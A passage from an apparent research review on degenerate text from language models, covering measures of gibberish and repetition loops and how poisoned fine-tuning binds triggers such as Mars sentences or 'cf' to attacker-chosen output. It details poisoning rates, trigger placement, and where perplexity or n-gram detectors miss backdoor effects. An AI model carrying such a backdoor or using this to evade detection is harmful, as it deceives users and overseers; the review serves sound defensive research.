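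Ordinary fine-tuning can produce loops that depend on the input, even when nobody has attacked the model. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a model that repeated the same sentence pattern up to the length limit on all 27 synthetic test inputs but only occasionally on real ones. The researchers think the model had overfitted to the format of its training examples, which the synthetic inputs closely resembled. The synthetic format would have looked much like a backdoor trigger to an outside tester.

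### What remedies achieve and cost

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy. It largely removed loops from the AIME responses, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than their teachers. In one version of the graph task, a model at temperature 1 took an average of 67 steps, while a perfect learner would need 25. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Duan and colleagues still found digit loops at temperature 1, and they warn that higher temperatures often make reasoning less accurate.

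Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum can fail, because the probability of continuing the loop may rise too high for the penalty to offset. A penalty that keeps growing will eventually break the loop under nucleus sampling, as long as it outgrows the score advantage that the loop's tokens have over unused tokens.

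One popular penalty, DRY, grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) found that it roughly halved the loop rate of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters without lowering their scores on standard tests, including the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. Chen and Wang, by contrast, measured a loss of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K and a harder mathematics test. They attribute the loss to the constant reuse of expressions in mathematical working, which DRY penalises from the third repeated token on. The results may disagree because Chen and Wang mostly used much smaller models.

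DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, which are common in lists and tables. In 1,800 outputs of this kind from five models, 319 loops ran to the length limit with the default settings and 150 with DRY. Chen and Wang's alternative, which counts how often the same continuation has already occurred, left only one loop. It did not reduce accuracy in mathematics, but it made the models worse at copying text on request. In 160 copying attempts, one model's successes fell from 126 to 76 and another's from 120 to 62. With DRY, they fell to 29 and 17.

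Changes to training avoid some of these drawbacks. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences and taught it to lower the probability of each further copy, which reduced repetition without harming perplexity. In the graph task, Pipis and colleagues addressed a different cause of loops, a model's tendency to return to branches it had already tried. Training examples that slightly favoured untried branches raised accuracy under greedy decoding from 44% to 100%. Developers still treat loops as a practical problem. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a separate training stage that uses the models' own looping outputs to teach them to produce a different token.

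*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) located the start of the first loop in degenerate outputs and corrected two tokens there. It concludes that this small change can often keep a model out of the loop.

### Loops and gibberish

A model can fall into a loop without an attack, and its own probabilities then help keep it there. An attacker who wants loops may therefore only need to trigger behavior the model already has. Random gibberish seems different, because none of these studies found a clean model that wrote random characters at ordinary settings. The closest example was randomly sampled GPT-2 text, which still consisted mostly of English words. Xu and colleagues found that random sentences became more probable with repetition, but the researchers had supplied those sentences.

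This suggests that an attacker has to train a model to produce gibberish but only has to trigger its existing tendency to repeat itself. None of these studies tests this inference. A direct test would poison some copies of a model to produce gibberish and others to repeat themselves, then compare how many poisoned samples each attack needs. If the inference is right, gibberish after a trigger is stronger evidence of tampering than repetition is, although faulty software or damaged weights could also produce random tokens.

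## How is degeneration measured?

Gibberish raises perplexity and repetitive loops lower it, so a measure that detects one can miss the other. Some measures score a single output, while others are meaningful only for a large collection of outputs. Most come from research on ordinary text generation, but one, Target Match, comes from research on backdoors.

### Perplexity under a judge model

An experimenter can score a generated text by giving it to a language model, called the judge, and computing the text's perplexity under that model. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens, the score is

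perplexity(y) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_judge(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}) )

Developers usually report a different perplexity, computed on text written by people. Jiang and colleagues call it C-Perplexity and use it to check that a poisoned GPT-2 still predicts clean text well. It is a poor measure of the model's own writing.

Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide a failure in part of the text. If fluent text has a perplexity of 10 under some judge and random tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, an output that is half random has a perplexity of about 316, but one in which only the last fifth is random has a perplexity of about 40. Two opposite failures can also cancel out. If an output starts with 20 random tokens and then loops for 80 tokens with a perplexity close to 1, the whole text has a perplexity of about 6, which looks unremarkable.

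Perplexity can be high even when the text isn't degenerate. If a model answers with one letter to which the judge model assigns a probability of 0.5%, the perplexity is 200, although a single letter isn't gibberish. Good text in a language that was rare in the judge's training data can also score high. Fluent text that is unrelated to the prompt usually gets a normal score, because the change of subject makes only the first few tokens improbable. After that, the judge can predict each token from the preceding words of the passage. If the experimenter leaves the prompt out of the calculation, the change of subject doesn't affect the score at all.

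### Repeated and distinct n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Welleck and colleagues measure repetition as the share of n-grams in an output that repeat an earlier one:

share of repeats = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

They mostly use n = 4 because people seldom repeat four-word sequences within a short passage, though they repeat single words all the time. In their Wikipedia text, 49% of words had already appeared in the previous 128 words.

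The score measures only exact repetition. One greedy continuation, which repeats the sentence "We're going to crash", scores 0.787. Another reports that a basketball player "was named" to a team on one date after another. A reader would notice that this one is stuck too, but the changing dates break up the exact matches, so it scores only 0.277.

The score also depends on how much text it covers. If a model writes 900 normal tokens and then repeats a four-token phrase for 100 more, about 9% of all four-grams are repeats. Within the last 100 tokens, the share is 96%. Scoring shorter windows and taking the highest score solves this problem if the repeated phrase is short enough to occur twice in one window. Holtzman and colleagues' test, which looks for a phrase that occurs three times at the end of a text, also detects late loops. But with their limit of 200 tokens, it cannot detect a loop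 whose repeated phrase is longer than 66 tokens, and it misses any loop that stops before the end of the text.

Distinct-n is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. For a single output, it equals one minus the share of repeats, so reporting both adds no information. It is more useful when calculated over many pooled outputs. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write the same 60-token passage after the trigger in 300 tests. If the passage has no repeated four-grams, each output looks normal by itself. The pooled outputs, however, contain 17,100 four-grams, of which only 57 are distinct, so distinct-4 is 0.3%. Any pool of text yields fewer new n-grams as it grows, so only pools of similar size are comparable.

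Self-BLEU also measures variety. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many n-grams a text shares with reference texts, and Self-BLEU uses a model's other outputs as the references. A lower score means more variety. Holtzman and colleagues compared each of 1,000 GPT-2 passages with 4,999 others. Greedy decoding scored 0.50, human text 0.31 and random sampling 0.28. Random sampling therefore produced more varied text than people did, but much of it was incoherent. Gibberish would have an even lower Self-BLEU and a nearly perfect distinct-n.

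### Compression ratio

File compressors such as gzip replace repeated strings with short references to an earlier copy, which makes them convenient detectors of repetition.

compression ratio = (size of the text in bytes) / (size after compression)

Compression ratio measures how repetitive a text is. The words "the ferry leaves at", repeated 25 times, take up 500 bytes, which gzip shrinks to roughly 45, a ratio of about 11. Ordinary English prose of the same length has a ratio below 2, and random tokens hardly shrink at all. A compressor works on characters, so the experimenter does not have to choose a tokenizer or an n-gram length. It can also find a long repeated passage as easily as a short one.

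Longer texts usually compress better, so compression ratios are only comparable between outputs of similar length. A compression test can miss endless counting, as an n-gram test can. Consecutive numbers share most of their digits, but the digits that change limit how far the text compresses, and the ratio may be no higher than for prose. Legitimate tables and lists can also have high ratios.

### A loop and gibberish compared

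One invented output of 100 tokens repeats the four-token phrase "the ferry leaves at" 25 times. Another, also invented and of the same length, consists of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 200,000.

Each 100-token output contains 97 four-grams. In the loop, only four of them are distinct, one starting at each word of the loop. The other 93 (96%) are repeats. The chance that the random output repeats even one four-gram is practically zero.

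The perplexities are just as far apart. Suppose the judge gives each of the first four tokens of the loop a probability of 1% and, once the pattern is established, gives each of the remaining 96 a probability of 99%. The perplexity is then

exp( −(4 × log 0.01 + 96 × log 0.99) / 100 ) ≈ 1.2

For the random output, a judge that gave each of the 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would yield a perplexity of exactly 200,000. No judge with that vocabulary can yield a lower perplexity on average, since the tokens follow no pattern. A real judge would yield a higher one because it is trained to predict language.

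A test that flags only perplexities above 100 therefore catches the gibberish but misses the loop, while a test for repeated four-grams catches the loop but misses the gibberish. Measuring repetition directly makes more sense than adding a lower limit to the perplexity test, which would catch the loop but also flag some good text. For example, one of the normal samples published by Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, continues a copyright header with the terms of a software licence. Such wording is usually so common in training data that language models can predict it almost perfectly.

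### Distance from human text

Some measures compare a whole collection of outputs with a collection of human texts. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score of the same name that does this in several steps. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and an algorithm then sorts similar texts into clusters. Let P be the shares of human texts that fall into each cluster and Q the corresponding shares for the model. The score compares both with a mixture of the two:

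R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P_k log(P_k / R_k), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. KL(Q‖R) is large when the model writes things that people seldom write, and KL(P‖R) is large when the model fails to write things that people often do. As λ varies, the points

( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

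trace a curve, where c is a fixed scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve. It is 1 when P and Q are identical and approaches 0 when they have nothing in common.

Gibberish, loops and a single passage written over and over should all lower the score, because they put the model's outputs into clusters that contain few human texts. This breadth is useful, but a low score does not show which failure occurred. Computing the score also requires many texts, and the result depends on the model and clusters used to compute it. The score cannot be used to identify individual bad outputs.

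A MAUVE score computed on the continuations alone can miss text that is unrelated to its prompt. Shuffling a set of good continuations so that each one follows the wrong prompt would not change the score.

### Output length and the length limit

Length is the simplest measure and the most direct one for non-termination. Gao and colleagues use the average number of tokens in the output as their main measure of success, with a limit of 16,384. A related measure is the share of N outputs that reach the limit L without an end-of-text token:

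limit rate = (1/N) Σ 1[output i reaches L tokens and has not ended]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues report average lengths instead of this rate, which leaves some of their results ambiguous. For example, their poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model produced an average of 4,484.5 tokens after the trigger. If some outputs were normal answers of about 135 tokens and the rest ran to the limit, about 27% failed to stop. But the average would be the same if every output ended by itself after about 4,500 tokens. We can conclude from the average that every output reached the limit only if the two are equal, as they were for some of their other models.

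The average also depends on the limit. When some outputs never end, doubling the limit almost doubles their contribution to the average, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The limit rate is more stable, provided the limit is far above the length of a normal answer.

Neither measure depends on what the text says. A long, useful article and repetitive text of the same length get the same score, and gibberish that ends after 150 tokens looks normal. Length can reveal very short outputs if the experimenter also checks for unusually low values, but an average alone may hide them because one endless output outweighs many empty ones.

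### Ratings by people and models

Holtzman and colleagues argue that statistics cannot properly measure whether a text is coherent, so they also asked people. For each decoding method, 20 people rated each of 200 passages for how typical it seemed. Because a model that wrote the same excellent passage every time would get excellent ratings, the researchers also used HUSE, a score that combines the ratings with the probability that the model gives each text. A classifier tries to distinguish human from generated passages using only the rating and the probability, and the score is high when the classifier fails. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and random sampling 0.67.

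Human ratings depend on who the raters are. Welleck and colleagues showed people two continuations of the same text and asked which was more natural. Crowdworkers preferred their best model to ordinary nucleus sampling in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. Raters who worked in language research preferred it in 83%. Raters would probably agree more about random characters than about these fairly subtle differences, but they could disagree in the same way about fluent text that drifts away from its subject.

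A language model can rate far more outputs than people can. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10, but only for inputs without the trigger, to check that the poisoned models still worked normally. The version of GPT-4o trained with a poisoned sample scored 9.4 on one set of questions, the same as the version trained without it. Rare failures barely change such an average. If 1% of the answers fell from 9 to 1, it would drop by only 0.08. A single quality score also doesn't distinguish a loop from an empty answer, so it is better to ask the rater which of the five outcomes occurred. People should then check a sample of the model's ratings, as the 2020 study of offensive completions did for the toxicity detector.

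### Criteria in backdoor studies

Four studies of degenerate or unrelated output use four different criteria for success.

| Study | Criterion | What scores the output | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Perplexity above 100 | Llama-3-8B-instruct | Loops, unrelated text |
| Souly and colleagues | Average perplexity rises by more than 50 after the trigger | No separate judge named | Loops, unrelated text |
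| Gao and colleagues | Average output length | A token count | Gibberish or unrelated text of normal length |
| Jiang and colleagues | Target Match | A search for chosen phrases | Everything except the chosen text |

Zhang, Rando and colleagues score each output separately, so they can report a success rate, the share of outputs that count as gibberish. Their judge is also independent of the models they poisoned. The threshold of 100 is somewhat arbitrary, but random Unicode characters should score far above it.

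Souly and colleagues measure a difference between averages instead:

rise = (average perplexity with the trigger) − (average perplexity without it)

They describe a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a sign of noticeable degradation. This does not show how many outputs are degenerate. If 90% of the outputs kept a perplexity of 20 and the rest reached 520, the ordinary average would rise from 20 to 70, enough to count as a success. But the final rises in their successful runs were above 200, so the exact threshold hardly affects their conclusions.

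The paper mentions no separate model for scoring the text. Anthropic's account of the study defines perplexity as "the likelihood of each generated token in the model's output", which suggests that each poisoned model scored its own text but does not fully confirm it.

It could matter whether the model scores its own text or an independent judge does. When a model generates text at temperature 1 and scores it in the same context, the perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model was choosing between at each step. A model that has learned to produce a different random sequence each time will have high perplexity, as the attacker intends. If a model had instead memorised one fixed string of nonsense, it would predict each token with near certainty, so the string's perplexity would be close to 1, although an independent judge would still flag it. Souly and colleagues used newly drawn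 random tokens in each poisoned document, so memorisation is unlikely to have affected their results, but their criterion could miss an unknown backdoor that produces memorised text.

For the same reason, the two perplexity thresholds can't be compared directly. In Anthropic's charts, perplexity without the trigger is about 25 to 50 for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and below about 30 for the two largest. A rise of 50 would put these models somewhere between 50 and 100, apparently below the threshold used by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. But Llama-3-8B-instruct might give the same texts quite different scores.

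### Target Match

Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model had produced a particular text. They choose a set T of phrases from the target output and compute the average share of those phrases that appear in the model's outputs. For a set of inputs D,

Target Match(D) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} (1/|T|) Σ_{t in T} 1[t appears in the output for x]

P-Target Match is the Target Match score on inputs with the trigger, and C-Target Match is the score on inputs without it. An attacker wants a high P-Target Match and a low C-Target Match.

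The obvious alternative is ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between a text and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and combines the share of the output's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. In terms of word counts, it is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × (matching words) / (words in the output + words in the reference)

Jiang and colleagues use constructed examples to show that ROUGE can fail in either direction. In one, the attacker wants the model to put "The following news is fake:" before an otherwise correct summary. The model writes only the correct summary, so the attack has failed. But all 17 words of the summary appear in the 22-word target, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 17 / (17 + 22), or 0.87. In another example, the attacker wants every number replaced by 0.1234. The model leaves the numbers out and still scores 0.91. Target Match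 is 0 in both cases.

Text completion produces the opposite error, a low ROUGE-1 score for a successful attack. The model receives an email that breaks off mid-sentence, finishes the sentence in 24 words and then writes the attacker's eight-word medical sentence exactly. The 24 additional words reduce ROUGE-1 to 2 × 8 / (32 + 8), or 0.4. Target Match is 1 because it does not count those words.

C-Target Match can similarly expose a backdoor that activates when it should not. If the poisoned model puts the "fake" label on a summary when there is no trigger, the summary still has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.87 against the correct answer and appears good, but its C-Target Match is 1, which shows that the backdoor is not hidden at all.

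These examples are convincing evidence that Target Match works as an experimental measure. It works especially well with the rare medical terms in Jiang and colleagues' main target. With common phrases, researchers would need to compare the score with a clean model's.

However, measuring Target Match requires knowing the target phrases. The experimenter who planted the backdoor knows them, but a defender who examines a downloaded model usually does not. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the text around the phrases, so the GPT-2 output that reached its medical target and then repeated a sentence would get full credit. An average of 50% could mean that half of the outputs contain every phrase or that every output contains half of them.

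### Controls

Whichever measure an experimenter uses, the basic control is to give the same model the same prompts without the trigger. This shows whether the model writes badly in general, but not whether the trigger would also disturb a model without the backdoor, as a string of rare characters might.

Testing a clean model with the trigger shows whether the trigger phrase alone changes the output. Zhang, Rando and colleagues include this control, and so do Gao and colleagues. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a clean fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote 129.0 tokens on average without the trigger and 135.3 with it, so the phrase alone made little difference to output length.

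The four combinations of model and input give an estimate of the backdoor's effect:

effect = (poisoned model with trigger − poisoned model without) − (clean model with trigger − clean model without)

Suppose a poisoned model loops in 60% of outputs with the trigger and 5% without it, while a clean model loops in 15% with the trigger and 4% without it. The trigger raises the poisoned model's rate by 55 percentage points and the clean model's by 11, which leaves an effect of 44 points.

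Anthropic's charts show why this control is useful. For the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity with the trigger started at about 200 to 350, when the model had seen hardly any poisoned documents. It fell to between 50 and 100 before the backdoor made it climb again. The early peak probably occurred because a barely trained model handles unfamiliar strings badly. A tester with only that early checkpoint and no clean model might have mistaken the high perplexity for a sign of a backdoor. The runs with 100 poisoned documents partly served as a control, because their perplexity never climbed again.

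Another control uses near-triggers, which are strings that look like the trigger but differ from it.

near-trigger accuracy = (near-trigger inputs with normal output) / (all near-trigger inputs)

Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy alongside clean accuracy, the share of normal outputs on inputs with no trigger. One Llama model that they trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger had a clean accuracy of 100% but a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, so strings similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. Near-trigger accuracy depends on how closely the chosen strings resemble the trigger, and a test with only very different strings would be too easy.

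Near-trigger accuracy was defined for the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, but not for the gibberish experiments. The perplexity results therefore don't show how precisely the models had learned the trigger. A model that wrote gibberish after any unusual string in the same format would still pass the test on prompts without the trigger, but its backdoor would be much easier to discover.

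Decoding settings have to be the same in every condition, because changing them between the clean and triggered runs could produce a difference without any backdoor. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, the perplexity of GPT-2's output was 22.73 with plain random sampling, 10.25 at temperature 0.9, and 3.48 when the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at temperature 0.7. Greedy decoding is a particularly poor choice for detecting loops in a model like GPT-2, because if a clean model already loops in 74% of outputs, a backdoor can add at most 26 percentage points.

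A low measured rate of degenerate output is less certain when fewer inputs are tested. If 300 normal inputs produce no degenerate output, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. Differences between training runs add uncertainty too, so Souly and colleagues trained each of their gibberish configurations three times with different random seeds.

### A set of measures for all five outcomes

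A few measures together can cover every kind of degenerate text described earlier. Perplexity and repetition should be measured over short windows, perhaps 100 tokens each, so that a long normal passage cannot mask degenerate text.

| Outcome | Measure | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Perplexity under a separate, clean judge | Very high in at least one window |
| Repetition loop | Share of repeated four-grams | Very high in at least one window |
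| Non-termination | Length limit and end-of-text token | The output reaches the limit without ending |
| Very short or empty output | Number of tokens | Far fewer than a clean model writes for the same prompt |
| Unrelated text | Relevance to the prompt | No closer to its own prompt than to others |

Relevance is the hardest of these to automate. One option is to compare how well the judge predicts the output after its own prompt x and after a different prompt x′ from the same test set:

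relevance = (1/n) ( log p_judge(y | x) − log p_judge(y | x′) )

A passage about basalt should be about equally probable after a prompt about a ferry and after one about a contract, so its relevance should be close to zero. The experimenter has to remove the trigger from the prompt before scoring, because a trigger made of ordinary sentences could make some outputs more probable. When a model completes a sentence correctly and then changes the subject, the later text should be scored separately. That score may still be a weak measure of relevance, because a judge predicts the later part of a passage mainly from the earlier part. People, or a model whose ratings people have checked, should therefore judge the relevance of at least a sample of the outputs.

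The thresholds should come from a clean model's outputs on the same kind of prompt, which allows for legitimate repetition, as in song lyrics. An experimenter could set each threshold to flag only 1% of those outputs. With five tests, up to 5% of normal outputs would then fail at least one, and the baseline has to include this false-alarm rate.

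## How does poisoned fine-tuning tie a trigger to unrelated text?

Fine-tuning on poisoned data maximises the same quantity as ordinary fine-tuning, the total log probability of each desired output y given its input x:

Σ_(x,y) Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1})

In a poisoned pair, the input x contains the trigger and the output y is the attacker's text. The model learns to write the attacker's text only after the trigger because this rule fits the whole dataset better than any rule that ignores the trigger.

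### How a few examples create a rule

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the answer repeats the user's suggestion. After training, the model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that comes with the phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly.

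A short calculation shows why training favours such a rule. Suppose 5 of 100 training examples contain the trigger and the attacker's passage, and reduce the model's task to deciding whether to start that passage. A model that ignores the trigger does best by giving the passage a probability of 5% everywhere. Its average loss is then

−(0.05 log 0.05 + 0.95 log 0.95) ≈ 0.20

A model that uses the trigger can bring the loss close to zero by making the passage nearly certain after the trigger and nearly impossible otherwise. If only 1 example in 100 is poisoned, a model that ignores the trigger has a loss of about 0.06, so learning to use the trigger lowers the loss much less than it would at a higher poisoning rate. This is probably one reason why attacks succeed more often when more of the examples are poisoned.

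The trigger mainly has to make the model start the passage. Once a model has memorised a sentence and written its opening words, those words are enough to predict the rest, so most of the passage hardly depends on the trigger.

### Why the rule stays confined to the trigger

If the dataset contained only poisoned examples, a model could also reach a loss of zero by writing the attacker's passage after every input, with or without the trigger. Clean examples rule out this simpler solution because a model that always writes the passage predicts them very badly.

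Clean data can help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found small sets of poisoned examples that did not produce a backdoor by themselves but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They explain this with a toy model in which the poisoned examples leave it unclear which feature matters, and the clean ones identify it as the trigger. Their experiments covered misaligned behaviour in language models and an image classifier, but not degenerate text. If the result carries over to degenerate text, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

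Clean examples rule out only the incorrect trigger rules that they contradict. If the trigger is a sentence about Mars and no clean example mentions astronomy, the model may learn to produce degenerate text after anything about planets, because that rule fits the data as well as the intended one. In the 2020 study of offensive completions, one word of a two-word trigger often activated the backdoor until the researchers added training examples in which normal text followed just one of the words.

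### Experiments with GPT-2

Jiang and colleagues studied text completion in two papers, published in 2023 and 2024. Their attacker can add samples to the fine-tuning data but cannot see the model's weights or influence the training run. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and two datasets. The first contains 512-token passages from Wikipedia, with 9,321 for training and 1,102 for testing. The second contains the first 128 tokens of emails between employees of the energy company Enron, with 5,884 for training and 810 for testing.

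The triggers are phrases about Mars, which is unrelated to the rest of the text. The target output is the medical passage described earlier, and Target Match measures success.

The 2023 paper trained GPT-2 for 20 passes over the data and let it write up to 500 tokens after Wikipedia text and 250 after emails. The trigger appeared at the start of the input, whole at a random point, or split into three scattered pieces. The table gives Target Match on inputs with the trigger, averaged over three runs.

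| Data | Training method | Poisoning rate | Trigger at the start | Trigger at a random point | Trigger in scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Full fine-tuning | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | Full fine-tuning | 5% | 4% | 61% | 42% |
| Wikipedia | Full fine-tuning | 10% | 45% | 99% | 91% |
| Wikipedia | Prefix-tuning | 1% | 16% | 22% | 3% |
| Wikipedia | Prefix-tuning | 5% | 98% | 98% | 91% |
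| Wikipedia | Prefix-tuning | 10% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Emails | Full fine-tuning | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emails | Full fine-tuning | 5% | 21% | 66% | 66% |
| Emails | Full fine-tuning | 10% | 79% | 94% | 87% |
| Emails | Prefix-tuning | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Emails | Prefix-tuning | 5% | 79% | 40% | 93% |
| Emails | Prefix-tuning | 10% | 86% | 54% | 98% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning needs at least 5% poisoned data when the trigger is at the start, but this overstates the attack's strength. At 5%, the trigger at the start produced only 4% of the target phrases on Wikipedia text and 21% on emails. The other two placements produced between 42% and 66%, so the 5% figure fits them better.

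The failures at 1% show that learning when to start the medical passage is harder than learning the passage itself. The researchers attached the passage to test texts and measured the perplexity of the combined text. On Wikipedia text without a trigger, perplexity was about 33 for a model fine-tuned only on clean data and about 13 after full fine-tuning with 1% poisoned samples. The drop suggests that the poisoned model had learned the passage, yet it almost never wrote it, even after the trigger.

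The poisoned models still predicted clean text well, with perplexity rising by at most about 0.3 from a baseline of roughly 26 across all these settings. They seldom produced the medical terms without the trigger. Target Match on clean inputs stayed below 1% after full fine-tuning, but with prefix-tuning it reached about 5% in the worst case (emails with 10% poisoning and the trigger at a random point). At that rate, a user would eventually notice the unprompted references to kidney failure, but a standard perplexity test would not detect them.

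Neither paper tested inputs similar to the trigger, such as a sentence about Venus. The clean test inputs were ordinary emails and encyclopedia text, so the results don't show whether GPT-2 had learned the particular phrase or would have responded to any sentence about a planet.

### Why completion was harder than summarization

The same papers include experiments on summarization with T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters. With full fine-tuning, 1% poisoning and the trigger at the start, Target Match was over 99% for summaries of both US Congressional bills and news articles. The same settings gave practically 0% in text completion.

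Comparing percentages exaggerates the contrast, because the summarization datasets were larger. One percent of the bills is about 190 samples, compared with about 90 for Wikipedia text and 60 for emails. But sample count doesn't explain the whole difference. With the trigger at the start, about 470 poisoned samples of Wikipedia text, 5% of that dataset, still produced only 4% of the target phrases.

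The way the tasks define an output may explain part of the remaining difference. In summarization, y is a short text and the attacker replaces all of it. In completion, the model learns to predict every token of the sample, including the ordinary Wikipedia text or email before the passage, so the attacker's text makes up a smaller part of what it learns from each poisoned sample. The model also has to switch to the attacker's text partway through an existing text, which it doesn't have to do when writing a summary. Jiang and colleagues did not test either explanation. They also used a different model for each task, so some of the difference could come from the models.

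### The length of the prefix

Prefix-tuning adds a prefix of "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model processes at every layer as if they came before the input. These numbers have to encode everything the model learns in fine-tuning, including any backdoor.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of virtual tokens in the prefix from 20 to 80, with 5% poisoning and the trigger at the start. Target Match rose from about 20% to 80% on Wikipedia text and from 0% to almost 100% on emails. They had expected this because a longer prefix has more capacity to distinguish triggered inputs and store the response.

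A developer who used a short prefix as protection would give up some performance on emails but little on Wikipedia text. Clean perplexity on emails fell from above 28 to 25 as the prefix grew, while on Wikipedia text it stayed between 25 and 26 at every length.

A short prefix does not reliably protect against the attack. The 2023 paper also used 20 virtual tokens on Wikipedia text, and reached 98% with the same poisoning rate and placement that gave about 20% a year later. The most obvious difference is the length of the trigger, which was 13 words in the earlier experiment and seven in the later one. The longer trigger may have made up for the short prefix, but no experiment varied the two together.

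Full fine-tuning was more vulnerable than prefix-tuning for summarization. For completion, prefix-tuning was usually more vulnerable at poisoning rates of up to 5%, but at 10% which method was more vulnerable depended on where the trigger was.

### Where the trigger stands

The papers differ on the best placement for completion. The 2023 paper generally favours scattered pieces. The 2024 paper ranks the start of the input first, scattered pieces second and a single random point last.

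Some of this disagreement comes from the training method, because the later paper used only prefix-tuning. In the earlier full fine-tuning results, the start was the worst placement on both datasets at 5% and 10% poisoning. A single random point was clearly the best on Wikipedia text, which contradicts the 2023 paper's own conclusion that pieces work better.

The email experiments are easier to compare because both papers used the words "Mars", "fourth" and "planet" as the trigger and tested placement with 50 virtual tokens and 20 passes over the data. In the 2023 paper, scattering pieces of the trigger through the text beat putting it at the start by 12 or 13 percentage points. But the three runs with the trigger at the start varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points at 5% poisoning and 19 points at 10%, so both this gap and its reversal a year later could easily be chance. In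 both papers, a single random point was the worst placement for prefix-tuning on emails, by a much larger gap.

The Wikipedia experiments are harder to reconcile because the triggers and the number of virtual tokens differed, and the 2024 paper's ranking was less clear on this dataset. The standard deviation reported in 2023 for the trigger at the start is also zero to four decimal places, so the three runs must have been practically identical and cannot show how much a new training run would change the result.

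No placement is therefore clearly best for completion in general. All three worked in some settings, so a defender who checked only the start of an input would miss some triggers.

### Do rare words fail as triggers?

In the classifier tests described earlier, the rare string "cf" worked almost perfectly as a trigger. Jiang and colleagues tried it in 2024 for both summarization and completion, at 5% poisoning. It had almost no effect on some datasets and worked far less well than the Mars sentences on the others. On the Congressional bills, it also made the model confuse triggered and clean inputs, and with longer prefixes, Target Match exceeded 10% even without the trigger. They conclude that rare-word triggers are ineffective for text generation.

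Length was part of the problem. They describe a trigger by its length relative to the inputs:

R = (tokens in the trigger) / (average tokens in an input)

R was between 3% and 4% for the researchers' Mars phrases. A string of repeated "cf"s of the same length worked about as well as those phrases for summarization but less well for completion, so wording mattered for completion. Length mattered too, since success in completion fell to almost 0% on both datasets when the researchers cut the string to a quarter of its length.

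But an appendix to the 2023 paper undermines the general conclusion. In its experiment, a single "cf" preceded the text of the Congressional bills in 10% of the training samples. After full fine-tuning, T5-small reproduced the medical passage perfectly (a ROUGE score of 1.0) and summarized clean bills as well as an unpoisoned model did. After prefix-tuning on the same data, its ROUGE-1 score against the passage was only 0.12, close to an unpoisoned model's 0.09. The appendix's title, "Simple Trigger Does Not Work", is true only of the prefix-tuning result.

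The 2024 experiments used only prefix-tuning, so they cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the training method. The results in the appendix can, at least for summarization, and they suggest that the method made the difference. A plausible reason is that full fine-tuning can change how the model represents "cf", while prefix-tuning leaves that representation unchanged. One rare token among hundreds may then be too weak a signal, which would also explain why longer triggers helped.

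More recent evidence supports this reading. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to add a fixed sentence to their answers. They used LoRA, which also leaves the original weights fixed but trains small additions to them instead of a prefix. With "cf" as the trigger and 20% poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral added the sentence in 99.5% of triggered tests. Rare words can therefore work as triggers in text generation, even without full fine-tuning. However, none of these studies tested a single "cf" on GPT-2 with full fine-tuning, so the original question about completion remains open for that model.

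### Training a model to repeat its trigger

Wan and colleagues wanted a model to fail at any task, rather than produce a particular passage, whenever the input contained a phrase they had chosen, "James Bond". They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on 756 tasks, poisoned between 2 and 72 of these, and tested the models on 119 other tasks.

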